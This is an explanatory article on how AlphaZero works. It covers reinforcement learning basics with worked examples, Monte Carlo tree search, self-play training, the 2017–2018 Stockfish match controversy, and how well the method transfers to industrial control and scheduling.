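# AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and its transfer to real-world optimisation

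## Learning by trial and error, and why board games suit it

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It became stronger at each game than any human and the best earlier programs. The London company DeepMind, part of Google's parent Alphabet, described it in a preprint in December 2017 and in the journal *Science* a year later. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no human games to imitate.

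AlphaZero is based on reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions to take, using the rewards that follow them. This definition isn't specific to games. Like playing a game, scheduling a factory or planning maintenance involves a long series of choices whose consequences show up late. Engineers noticed the resemblance, and *Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023) reviewed 129 peer-reviewed articles that apply AlphaZero-like methods to problems other than games. By late 2026 AlphaZero is an old program, but textbooks such as *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) still use its concepts to explain how machines master games. How well the method transfers to other problems depends a good deal on what the games themselves contributed to its success. Understanding that contribution requires these concepts, most of which can be explained with a toy example.

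### A robot that collects cans

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes a robot that picks up empty soda cans in an office. It runs on a battery and can tell only whether the charge is high or low, so it has two *states*. In either state, its *actions* include searching for cans and standing still until someone brings it one. When the charge is low, it can also drive home and recharge. The robot earns a *reward* of 1 for each can. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3.

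Sutton and Barto leave the remaining quantities as letters, but numbers make the example easier to follow. Suppose a completed search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1. A search started on high charge leaves the charge high 70% of the time and low otherwise. A search started on low charge drains the battery 40% of the time, and the rescuers then recharge it.

That is a complete *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a decision problem. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. The designer must therefore include in each state any part of the past that affects what happens next. If old batteries drained faster than new ones, "high" and "low" would not be enough, and the designer would have to add the battery's age. Similarly, a photograph of a chessboard does not show whether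 a king may still castle, or whether the position has already occurred twice. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) therefore include castling rights and repetition counts in AlphaZero's input, alongside the pieces.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. The *value* of a state is the total reward expected from that state onwards under a given policy. Since the robot never stops working, a plain total would grow without limit. The usual remedy is *discounting*: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total becomes

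G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much.

Values have a convenient property. The value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Sutton and Barto call this the Bellman equation, and for the search-then-recharge policy it gives two lines:

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.7 × v(high) + 0.3 × v(low)]

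v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

The solution is about 15.7 for high charge and 14.2 for low. On a low battery, waiting for one step and then returning to the policy is worth 1 + 0.9 × 14.2, or about 13.8, and searching for one step is worth about 13.3. Recharging is therefore the best choice, even though it is the only action that never earns a reward. With γ = 0, the robot would instead wait for cans forever on a low battery, and with these numbers it would do the same for any γ below roughly 0.59. Someone has to choose γ, and the choice changes what the robot does. AlphaZero's designers could leave discounting out because a game ends and the only reward comes at the end.

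### With a model and without one

A robot that has the transition probabilities used in the calculation above can work out its policy before it leaves the dock. These probabilities form a *model*, which is anything that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. A model can be a set of exact rules, a simulator or a trained network. Choosing actions by running a model forward is called *planning*.

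A robot that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn by trying actions. For each combination of charge and action, it can keep a running average of the discounted rewards that followed. With enough visits, those averages approach the true values of its policy. This is a *model-free method*, which means it learns a policy or values from experience without using a model to look ahead.

Learning is difficult because the robot also chooses the experience it learns from. Suppose its first two searches happen to find nothing. If it always takes the action with the best average so far, it will wait from then on and never discover that searching yields twice as much. It has to *explore*, sometimes taking an action that looks worse, but it also has to *exploit* what it already knows, or it will collect few cans. Sutton and Barto remark that mathematicians have studied this trade-off for decades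 without resolving it. When outcomes are random, the robot must repeat each action many times to get a reliable average. A model-free robot must also run its battery flat, probably more than once, to learn about the −3 penalty.

Planning is not always better, though, because it needs a reasonably accurate model. Sutton and Barto expect model-free methods to have the advantage where building that model is the hard part of the problem. Kemmerling and colleagues point out that a learned policy takes a lot of computation to train but almost none to pick an action, while look-ahead by tree search needs no training but starts afresh in every situation. AlphaZero combines the two by using a neural network trained on past games to guide a tree search through possible future moves.

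How can a result at the end of a game improve a move near the beginning? Sutton and Barto show this with tic-tac-toe. The player keeps a table with one number per position, an estimate of its chance of winning from there. Won positions get 1, lost and drawn ones get 0, and every other position starts at 0.5. Mostly the player picks the move that leads to the highest number, with an occasional random move for exploration. After each non-random move it shifts the number of the earlier position S a small fraction α of the way towards that of the later position S′:

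V(S) ← V(S) + α × [V(S′) − V(S)]

Over many games the ones and zeros at the end work their way back to the opening.

A table works for tic-tac-toe, but chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ positions and Go roughly 10¹⁷⁰, according to the estimates Plaat collects. A program will only ever see a tiny fraction of these, so it has to judge new positions by their similarity to ones it has seen, which a neural network can do. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro combined a neural network with this kind of update to produce a backgammon program that eventually outplayed the best humans.

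### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Computers took much longer to master Go. Programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away. Then, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top professionals, 4–1 in Seoul.

AlphaGo learned a lot from human players. In Sutton and Barto's account, DeepMind first trained a network to predict expert moves, using a database of nearly 30 million. A second network started as a copy of the first and improved through *self-play*, training in which the same learning program makes every player's moves. A third estimated who would win from a given position. A small, fast fourth network, also trained on human moves, chose the moves in *rollouts*, which estimate a situation's value by playing it out to its end with a quick policy. The main networks' input covered more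 than the positions of the stones, with 48 features for every point on the board, including the number of opposing stones that a move there would capture.

It was far from obvious that the program could do without the human games. DeepMind's team had found that AlphaGo played better against people when its search took candidate moves from the network that imitated experts than from the one improved by self-play. The team guessed that self-play had tuned the second network to optimal replies, at the expense of the wider range of moves that humans make.

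In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Its algorithm, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), uses reinforcement learning alone, with no human data and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained the motive in *AlphaGo Zero*, writing that for some problems human knowledge is "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". DeepMind also dropped AlphaGo's hand-picked features and rollouts, replaced its several networks with one, and brought tree search into training, whereas AlphaGo had used it only in play.

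AlphaGo Zero was still a Go program. A Go position means the same after a rotation or a reflection, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. It also allowed for only two outcomes, a win or a loss, and its designers had tuned the search settings to Go. After each round of training, the new version had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier version before it could replace it in generating games.

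AlphaZero removed all of that within two months. Silver and colleagues had it predict the expected result, so that draws count, and made no use of symmetry, which chess lacks because pawns only move forward. A single network updates continually, without any contest between versions. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game but kept the same settings, except for the amount of random exploration. The final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, adds the learning-rate schedule as a second exception.

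The preprint lists the knowledge of the games that AlphaZero still used. The network's input and output have the shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves sets the scale of the exploration, and game length is capped. Most importantly, the program has perfect knowledge of the rules, which it uses to generate the positions that follow from any move, recognise the end of a game and score it. These rules give it an exact model of the environment, which, Kemmerling and colleagues observe, "is simply assumed to be given" in AlphaZero.

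### What chess and Go supply

DeepMind was fairly careful about how general the result was. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, wrote of "potentially any perfect information game", and conceded that AI systems often fail on even slightly modified versions of a task they have mastered. Perfect information is one of the standard criteria Plaat uses to classify games. In chess, shogi and Go, two players take turns, one's gain is the other's loss, and nothing is hidden. Backgammon adds dice, and poker hides cards. In the video game StarCraft, players all act at once and each sees only part of the map.

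Several other properties are so ordinary that a chess player would hardly think to list them. The moves form a finite list. AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves in chess, or 362 in Go, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero. The result is beyond dispute: −1, 0 or +1, straight from the rules. (The designers did have to make one decision of their own here, which was to count chess and shogi games that ran too long as draws.)

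Board games also allow a huge amount of practice. AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million games in nine hours, well over a thousand a second. A plant that tested one production schedule a day would need about 120,000 years to collect as many trials. Generating the games used only computing time, but a lot of it, as DeepMind ran 5,000 specialised processors for the purpose. Losing a game caused no damage that anyone had to repair. The program also served as its own opponent, which played at random when the learner did and improved at the same pace.

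Industrial problems differ from board games, even in textbook examples. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make useful chemicals. The actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, which vary continuously, and the state comes from sensor readings that may arrive late. Another is an oil refinery, where the controller balances yield, cost and quality, using costs that someone has to specify. This kind of process control also has no natural end at which to score the result.

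| What chess and Go supply | Usual state in a factory |
|---|---|
| Exact, known rules | Engineers know part of how the plant behaves and have to measure or guess the rest |
| No chance | The same decision turns out differently with a breakdown, a late delivery or a poor batch of material |
| Everything visible | Sensors cover some quantities, with noise and delay; wear inside a machine stays hidden |
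| A finite list of moves | Many settings vary continuously, and several change at once |
| An unambiguous result | Yield, cost and quality conflict, and someone has to set their weights |
| Free and fast repetition | Each trial takes real hours, material and machine time |
| Harmless failure | A bad trial can spoil a batch, break a machine or injure someone |
| An opponent always available at the right strength | There is usually no opponent, and the difficulty of the work does not adjust to the learner |

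These properties are linked. Exact rules allow a game to take place entirely inside a computer, which is why AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours and why its losses were harmless. A factory without exact rules therefore usually cannot repeat trials quickly or fail harmlessly either, unless its engineers can build a simulator good enough to stand in for the plant.

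## How AlphaZero chooses a move

On its turn, AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to try out continuations on an internal board. It can't try them all, because with 30 legal moves a turn there are more than 700 million ways to play the next six moves. AlphaZero therefore uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures step by step and spends most effort on promising branches.

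The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. The trained network guides the tree's growth by providing a probability for each legal move, called the move's *prior*, and an estimate of the game's result from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to +1 (a win).

### One simulation at a time

The search consists of many short passes through the tree, called *simulations*. Kemmerling and colleagues divide each of them into four phases.

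During *selection*, the program starts at the root and repeatedly follows the most promising move for the player whose turn it is, until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. *Expansion* adds the legal moves from that position to the tree, each with its prior and a visit count of zero. For *evaluation*, AlphaZero uses the network's estimate, or the exact result under the rules if the game is already over. Older tree searches use a rollout instead, in the simplest case with random moves, which is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from.

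In *back-propagation*, the program retraces its path to the root. Every move on the path gets one more visit, and its average value Q shifts to include the new estimate v:

Q ← Q + (v − Q) / n

Here n is the number of visits, including this one. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) multiplies v by −1 after each turn, because what is good for White is equally bad for Black.

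A simulation that reaches a new position requires one run of the network, and these runs limit how fast the search can go. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move. According to Silver and colleagues, that takes about 40 milliseconds in chess.

### The selection rule

The program needs a definition of "most promising". In position s, it picks the move a with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

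Q(s,a) is the average value of the move so far for the player whose turn it is. P(s,a) is the prior. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that took this move from this position, and N(s) is the total for all moves from it. The constant c sets the weight of the second term.

That second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. It rises slightly each time a simulation picks another move from the same position, and drops when a simulation picks this one. The bonus is multiplied by the prior, so a move the network rates highly gets a large bonus from the start and is tried before one it rates poorly.

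Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves, so that √N(s) = 10:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10/71 ≈ 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 10/26 ≈ 0.12 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 × 10/6 ≈ 0.17 | 0.22 |

The next simulation goes to B. The network gave move A the highest prior probability, and A has received most of the simulations so far, but its results have been mediocre and it now ranks below C. If the average values stayed the same, B would get the next 46 simulations and C would get the one after that.

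The older rule, known as UCT (Upper Confidence Bound for Trees), has no learned prior:

W(s,a) / N(s,a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

W(s,a) is the number of wins after the move, so the first term is again an average result. The bonus depends only on visit counts. With the average values from the table, and again with c = 1, the scores are 0.36 for A, 0.63 for B and 1.01 for C. UCT would search C next because C has had only five visits. An unvisited move has an infinite bonus, so UCT must try every move once before it tries any move twice. On an empty Go board, that would use 362 of AlphaZero's 800 simulations, and the same requirement would apply at each position further down the tree.

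The prior saves this effort, but it can also mislead the search. If the network gives a strong move a prior close to zero, the bonus may stay too small for the search to visit that move even once. Czech and colleagues warn that the search may miss a critical move, so they send some simulations down random paths to make this less likely. An unvisited move also needs a starting value. Kemmerling and colleagues describe a starting value of 0, the same as a draw. Czech and colleagues use −1, a loss, which makes the search slower to leave a move that is going well. They also let c grow with the number of visits, from 2.5 at the start to about 6.4 after a million.

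### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations end, AlphaZero chooses a move using the visit counts at the root. In a match it plays the move with the most visits. In training it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count, so it would play A 70% of the time in the example above.

AlphaZero ignores the average values at this stage because the average of a move with one visit is just one estimate by the network, which could be badly wrong. A move collects many visits only if its value stays high as the search examines it further. The drawback is that visit counts take time to reflect a better move. If the search in the example stopped now, AlphaZero would play A in a match, although B's average is twice as high. B would need those 46 further simulations to overtake A in visits.

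Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the visit counts are heading towards. They showed that the share of visits each move receives approximates the probabilities y that maximise

Σ y(a) Q(s,a) − λ KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value of a move drawn from y. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far y departs from the network's priors, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. AlphaZero's formula implies a λ that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N(s). It is about 0.1 in the example and would be about 0.01 after 10,000 simulations. A short search therefore stays close to the priors, but the values it finds count for more as the search gets longer.

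For the three moves above, the exact solution is about 38% for A, 57% for B and 5% for C, compared with actual visit shares of 70%, 25% and 5%. Grill and colleagues proposed using the exact solution directly, and their version outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks. The advantage was clearest with few simulations, where AlphaZero's search is weak. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the exact solution is the one that gives every move the same score (about 0.25 in the example), and that in an ordinary search the scores move closer together as the search continues.

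### Comparison with alpha-beta search

For at least four decades before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs used *alpha-beta search*, which assumes that each side will choose its best move and skips any branch that cannot affect the result. Suppose the program finds a move for White that is worth at least 0.3 whatever Black does. It then examines another White move and finds a reply that brings its value down to 0.1. It can skip Black's other replies to that move because White already has a better option. The search saves the most work when it examines the best moves first, so programmers added many rules of thumb for ordering them.

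Stockfish, the open-source program that AlphaZero played against, judged positions by adding up features that people had designed and weighted, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. This is quick to compute. Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish searched 60 million positions a second, compared with 60,000 for AlphaZero.

AlphaZero nevertheless won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. In shogi it won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time. The preprint also reported that as thinking time increased from 40 milliseconds a move, AlphaZero's rating rose faster than Stockfish's or Elmo's. A longer search could also change how AlphaZero evaluated a position. DeepMind recorded the search tree for one position from a game against Stockfish at intervals between 100 and a million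 simulations. AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed one to d5.

Counting positions overstates the difference in computation between AlphaZero and Stockfish, because AlphaZero ran a large neural network for each position. Their hardware also differed. Stockfish had 44 ordinary processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores and four of Google's specialised chips.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gains more from extra time because of how its search handles errors. A neural network occasionally misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta search takes the best value at each turn, so if one of 20 equally good moves has an estimate that is far too high, it passes that estimate up the tree. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

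Averaging has its own weakness. If 29 of the opponent's 30 replies are harmless and one wins immediately, a plain average makes the move look safe. The selection rule corrects this by sending more and more simulations to the winning reply, but only once the search has found it. Chess programs that used tree search without a trained network were much weaker than alpha-beta programs, so the match against Stockfish is evidence for combining tree search with a trained network, and weaker evidence for tree search alone. In 2020, Stockfish added a small neural network to evaluate positions and kept its alpha-beta search.

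### Why look-ahead improves on the network

The search uses only the rules and the network's outputs, but it can choose better moves than the network alone because it also evaluates positions several moves ahead. If the network's evaluation of the current position fails to account for a capture, that capture may already have been made in a later position, where the network is much more likely to account for it. Some branches reach the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result.

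The estimates don't have to be very good, either, because the choice of a move depends only on how the options compare. For the can-collecting robot from the previous section, the best policy is to search on high charge and recharge on low, which makes the two states worth about 15.7 and 14.2. Suppose the robot instead estimates them at 5 and 3, and looks one step ahead. On low charge, recharging comes to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, waiting to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and searching to about 3.4, so it recharges. On high charge, searching beats waiting by 6.0 to 5.5. The robot makes the best choice in both states, even though its estimates are less than a third of the true values. It would make the same choices with any other pair of estimates, so long as the estimate for high charge is between about 1.1 and 3.7 more than the one for low.

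Looking further ahead makes up for even worse estimates. If the robot starts by valuing both states at zero and looks one or two steps ahead, it waits for cans when its battery is low. When it looks three steps ahead, it finds the best policy.

How much look-ahead helps varies by problem. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) measured this for MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model. Longer searches improved play markedly in Go. In Atari games the gain was small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy network already played well without any search. The team suspected that MuZero's model of the Atari games was less accurate, and that the network had learned during training much of what search would otherwise add.

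### Search as a Newton step

Dimitri Bertsekas, a control theorist at Arizona State University, gives a more general explanation in *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2021). He separates the training that produces the network from the search that uses it. He argues that the search amounts to one step of Newton's method for solving Bellman's equation, and that the trained network provides the starting point.

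Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess, solves the easier straight-line problem, and uses the solution as the next guess. Near the answer, each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, so the error shrinks quickly.

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrates the connection on a system with a single number as its state. Imagine a machine that has drifted x units from its correct setting. At each step, a controller applies a correction u, which changes the deviation to x + u, and the step costs x² + u². Control engineers usually count costs, so lower is better. With these numbers, the lowest possible total cost from x onwards is Kx² for some constant K, and Bellman's equation for the best policy becomes

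K = 1 + K / (1 + K)

The solution is about 1.618. Suppose the controller uses a guess instead of this value. It looks one step ahead, choosing the correction that minimises the cost of this step plus the guessed cost of everything afterwards.

Every fixed policy, such as "always correct half the deviation", also has a Bellman equation, whose right-hand side is a straight line. The curve in the best policy's equation follows the lowest of these lines at each point, because the best policy always takes the option with the lowest cost. One-step look-ahead picks the policy whose line is lowest at the guess. That line touches the curve there, so it is the tangent. Solving the straight-line equation gives the true cost of the chosen policy, which is exactly the next estimate from Newton's method.

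| Guess for K | True K of the policy chosen with it (best possible: 1.618) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 5.81 |
| 1 | 1.667 |
| 1.5 | 1.619 |
| 3 | 1.667 |
| 10 | 1.842 |

A guess of 10 is six times too high, but the resulting policy costs only 14% more than the best one. Guesses that are too low are worse here. With a guess of zero, the controller assigns no future cost to leaving the machine as it is, so it never corrects anything. Bertsekas uses the term *region of stability* for the set of guesses that keep the total cost finite.

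*Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* (Bertsekas, 2022) shows that only the first step of the look-ahead is the Newton step. The later steps refine the guess it starts from, so a longer look-ahead gives it a better starting point. In the machine example, looking two steps ahead turns the useless guess of 0 into a guess of 1, and the resulting policy costs only 3% more than the best. If a problem has finitely many states and actions and discounts future costs, a long enough look-ahead finds the best policy however bad the guess is.

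The argument assumes that the model is right and that the first step compares all the options exactly, whereas AlphaZero's search samples them selectively. The guess must also lie in the region of stability, and errors shrink fast only near the solution. The most awkward assumption for chess is a single decision-maker. The curve is the lower edge of a set of lines because one party always picks the option with the lowest value. An opponent who picks the highest destroys that shape, and Bertsekas notes that repeated Newton steps can then cycle. He develops most of the theory for problems without an opponent, and concedes that AlphaZero would fit it better if it played against an opponent whose moves it could predict perfectly.

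Bertsekas also concludes that the quality of play depends mostly on the search and only secondarily on training. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the weakness of chess programs that used tree search without a trained network. In chess, no practical search is long enough to make the quality of the starting evaluation unimportant.

The theory fits industrial control better, because a chemical plant has no opponent. Engineers there have long used *model predictive control*, in which a computer uses a model of the plant to optimise the next several steps, including an estimate of the costs after them, then applies only the first step and starts again. Bertsekas points out that AlphaZero has nearly the same design. The design can also adapt when conditions in the plant change, which board games never require. Engineers can update the model, and the look-ahead accounts for the change at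 the next step, even though the estimate of later costs is still the old one.

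## How self-play trains the network, and how strong it became

AlphaZero's search relies on the network's priors and values, which are useless at first because the network starts with random weights. They improve through self-play.

Before every move of a training game, the program runs a search and stores the position together with π, the share of the search's visits that each move received. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules and attaches the result, z, to every stored position. The value of z is +1 if the player to move in that position won, −1 if that player lost, and 0 for a draw.

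Meanwhile, a separate process picks random positions from recent games and adjusts the network to bring its priors p closer to π and its value v closer to z. The adjusted network plays the next games, which supply new examples. AlphaGo Zero picked its positions from the latest 500,000 games, so games played by much weaker early versions gradually dropped out.

### One update in numbers

Each adjustment aims to reduce a quantity called the *loss*:

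(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the *cross-entropy*, is the sum of −π log p over the legal moves and is smallest when p equals π. In the third, θ stands for all the network's weights and c is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). This term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual positions.

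The three-move example from the previous section can serve as a training position. The network gave moves A, B and C the priors p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and after 100 simulations the visit shares were π = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). Suppose the network valued the position at v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, so that z = 1. Then the two error terms are

(1 − 0.2)² = 0.64

−(0.70 ln 0.6 + 0.25 ln 0.3 + 0.05 ln 0.1) = 0.358 + 0.301 + 0.115 ≈ 0.77

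Although the second number is larger, training can't remove most of it, because the cross-entropy also reflects how spread out π is. Even a network that matched the search exactly would score about 0.75. The disagreement between the network and the search accounts for less than 0.03.

The update raises v towards 1 and shifts the moves' probabilities in proportion to π − p, which is +0.10 for A and −0.05 for each of the others. These changes are small because the network uses the same weights for every position, and each training step averages the adjustments from 4,096 positions.

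The update therefore raises move A's prior, although B did better in the search. The search stopped too early for the visit counts to reflect this. If the search had run for AlphaZero's usual 800 simulations with the same average values, B would have received nearly 80% of the visits, and the update would have raised B's prior instead.

The result z can also mislead. If a player wins from a poor position because the opponent blunders 40 moves later, the position still gets +1. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that a game yields only one noisy result, whereas the search provides a new π at every move. z is a good guide to a position's value only when averaged over many games.

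### The search as teacher

AlphaZero can improve by copying its own choices because those choices come from looking ahead, so a network that learns to predict the search becomes stronger. The next search then starts from better priors and values and finds better moves again. Theorists call this alternation *policy iteration*. The search improves the policy, and the results of the games show how good the improved policy is.

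DeepMind measured how much search added to AlphaGo Zero's strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that the fully trained program reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and that the same network reached 3,055 when it simply played the move with the highest prior probability. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion in 2015 using tree search on 176 graphics processors (GPUs).

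The network stops learning new moves from self-play when the search results match its priors. Short searches can cause this too soon because they tend to stay close to the priors. Wu cites informal experiments suggesting that, at least in Go, the best number of simulations for training the priors is not far from AlphaZero's 800.

The network learns what counts as winning only from the results at the end of games. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. But it was slow to understand "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn.

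### Making the program try other moves

A program that learns only from its own choices can get stuck. If the search overlooks a good move because its prior is too low, π stays near zero, and the next network learns to ignore the move too. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the priors at the root of every training search:

P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η

Here η is a random set of probabilities over the legal moves, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter α determines how evenly the noise spreads. DeepMind set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. With these settings, most of the noise falls on a few moves. If a move with a prior of 0.001 draws η = 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.05, and the search will probably try it. If the move turns out well, the search visits it more and the next update raises its prior;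 otherwise the search soon drops it.

Choosing training moves at random, in proportion to their visits, adds further variety. AlphaGo Zero did this only for the first 30 moves of each game and then always played the most-visited move. It resigned hopeless games to save computing time, but DeepMind switched resignation off in 10% of games to check how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, aiming to keep that rate below 5%.

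Wu found that the noise doesn't always work, because the search may drop a good move that looks bad at first. His Go program KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of simulations to any root move that has received at least one. With 800 simulations, a move with a noisy prior of 0.05 gets at least nine. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo subtracts the forced visits from π before training, unless the search came to rate the move highly. This keeps the network from learning to imitate the noise.

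### An opponent that keeps pace

Self-play also provides a suitable opponent. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so every position gets z = −1 and the results don't show which moves were better. The same problem arises against a very weak opponent, where every position gets +1. A learner playing a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, whatever its level. As both sides improve, the opponent learns to answer traps that used to win games, so the learner has to find something better.

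DeepMind did not see AlphaGo Zero cycle between strategies or forget how to handle ones it had once beaten, two problems that earlier researchers had warned self-play might cause. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero reached similar strength in every independent run. But a program trained only by self-play never meets a style of play that it doesn't produce itself, and researchers later exploited this gap to defeat very strong Go programs.

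### Scale and results

For each game, DeepMind trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs) to generate the self-play games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Generating games took more hardware because the search may run the network hundreds of times to produce a single training position.

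| Game | Training time | Overtook during training | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 30 hours | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The four hours of chess training that newspapers emphasised ran on 5,000 chips. That is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years of work for a single chip.

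The Go result is impressive in one respect, because AlphaZero won without the extra training data that AlphaGo Zero got from the board's symmetry. But it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind had trained for three days. DeepMind had also trained a larger version for 40 days, and did not try to train AlphaZero on that scale.

To test whether AlphaZero won at chess by steering games into openings it knew well, DeepMind had it play 1,200 games in 2017 that began from the 12 openings most popular among human players. AlphaZero won 290 and lost 24. It was much less dominant as Black, winning 48 and losing 19 of 600 games, and in one line of the Sicilian Defence it lost more games as Black than it won. It had discovered all 12 openings by itself during training and had played each frequently at some stage.

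### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The 1,000 chess games in the table were DeepMind's second match. The preprint of December 2017 had reported a match of 100 games, of which AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* collected the first reactions of leading players, most of whom were amazed. Hikaru Nakamura was sceptical, and believed that AlphaZero had run on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like a laptop.

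Tord Romstad, who co-created Stockfish, made more specific objections. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and use more time on them. DeepMind had used a year-old version and run it on 64 threads (parallel streams of computation), far more than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory for storing positions already analysed. Romstad thought normal conditions would have produced many more draws. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival program Komodo, added in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book, so a fairer opponent would have had one too.

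DeepMind changed most of this for the paper in *Science*:

| Objection to the 2017 match | Conditions in 2018 |
|---|---|
| One minute for every move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| 64 threads and 1 GB of memory for analysed positions | 44 threads on 44 processor cores, and 32 GB |
| Year-old version of Stockfish | Same version in the main match, and an extra match against the newest version as of January 2018 |
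| No opening book | An extra match against a Stockfish with a strong book |
| Unequal hardware | Still different: AlphaZero had four TPUs as well as 44 cores |

ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) notes that Stockfish also received endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. AlphaZero won all the main and extra matches at full thinking time. chess24 reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when DeepMind cut AlphaZero's time to a thirtieth of Stockfish's.

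Romstad's prediction about draws was nevertheless right, as their share rose from 72% to 84%. If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to about 57%, and its lead fell from 100 Elo points to about 50. A lead of that size does not last long in computer chess. When the Stockfish team announced version 14 in 2021, it estimated that Stockfish had gained about 80 Elo points a year over the previous five years.

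The objection about hardware is harder to settle. Nakamura was mistaken about the supercomputer, which DeepMind needed for training but not for the match. Silver and colleagues compare one of AlphaZero's four chips to a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. But Stockfish could not use graphics cards at all, and AlphaZero would have been very slow without them or similar chips, so no single machine would have been fair to both. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", and he found that difference the most exciting thing about the match because chess now had two completely different kinds of superhuman player.

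### Learning with and without human games

To test the effect of ignoring human games, DeepMind trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players from a database of online games. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. Even so, the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

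In Go, self-play can therefore surpass the limit of what imitation achieves. The evidence is weaker on whether human games are a useful starting point for self-play. The closest comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. However, Master also used hand-designed features and rollouts, so the result cannot show how much the human games contributed to its defeat.

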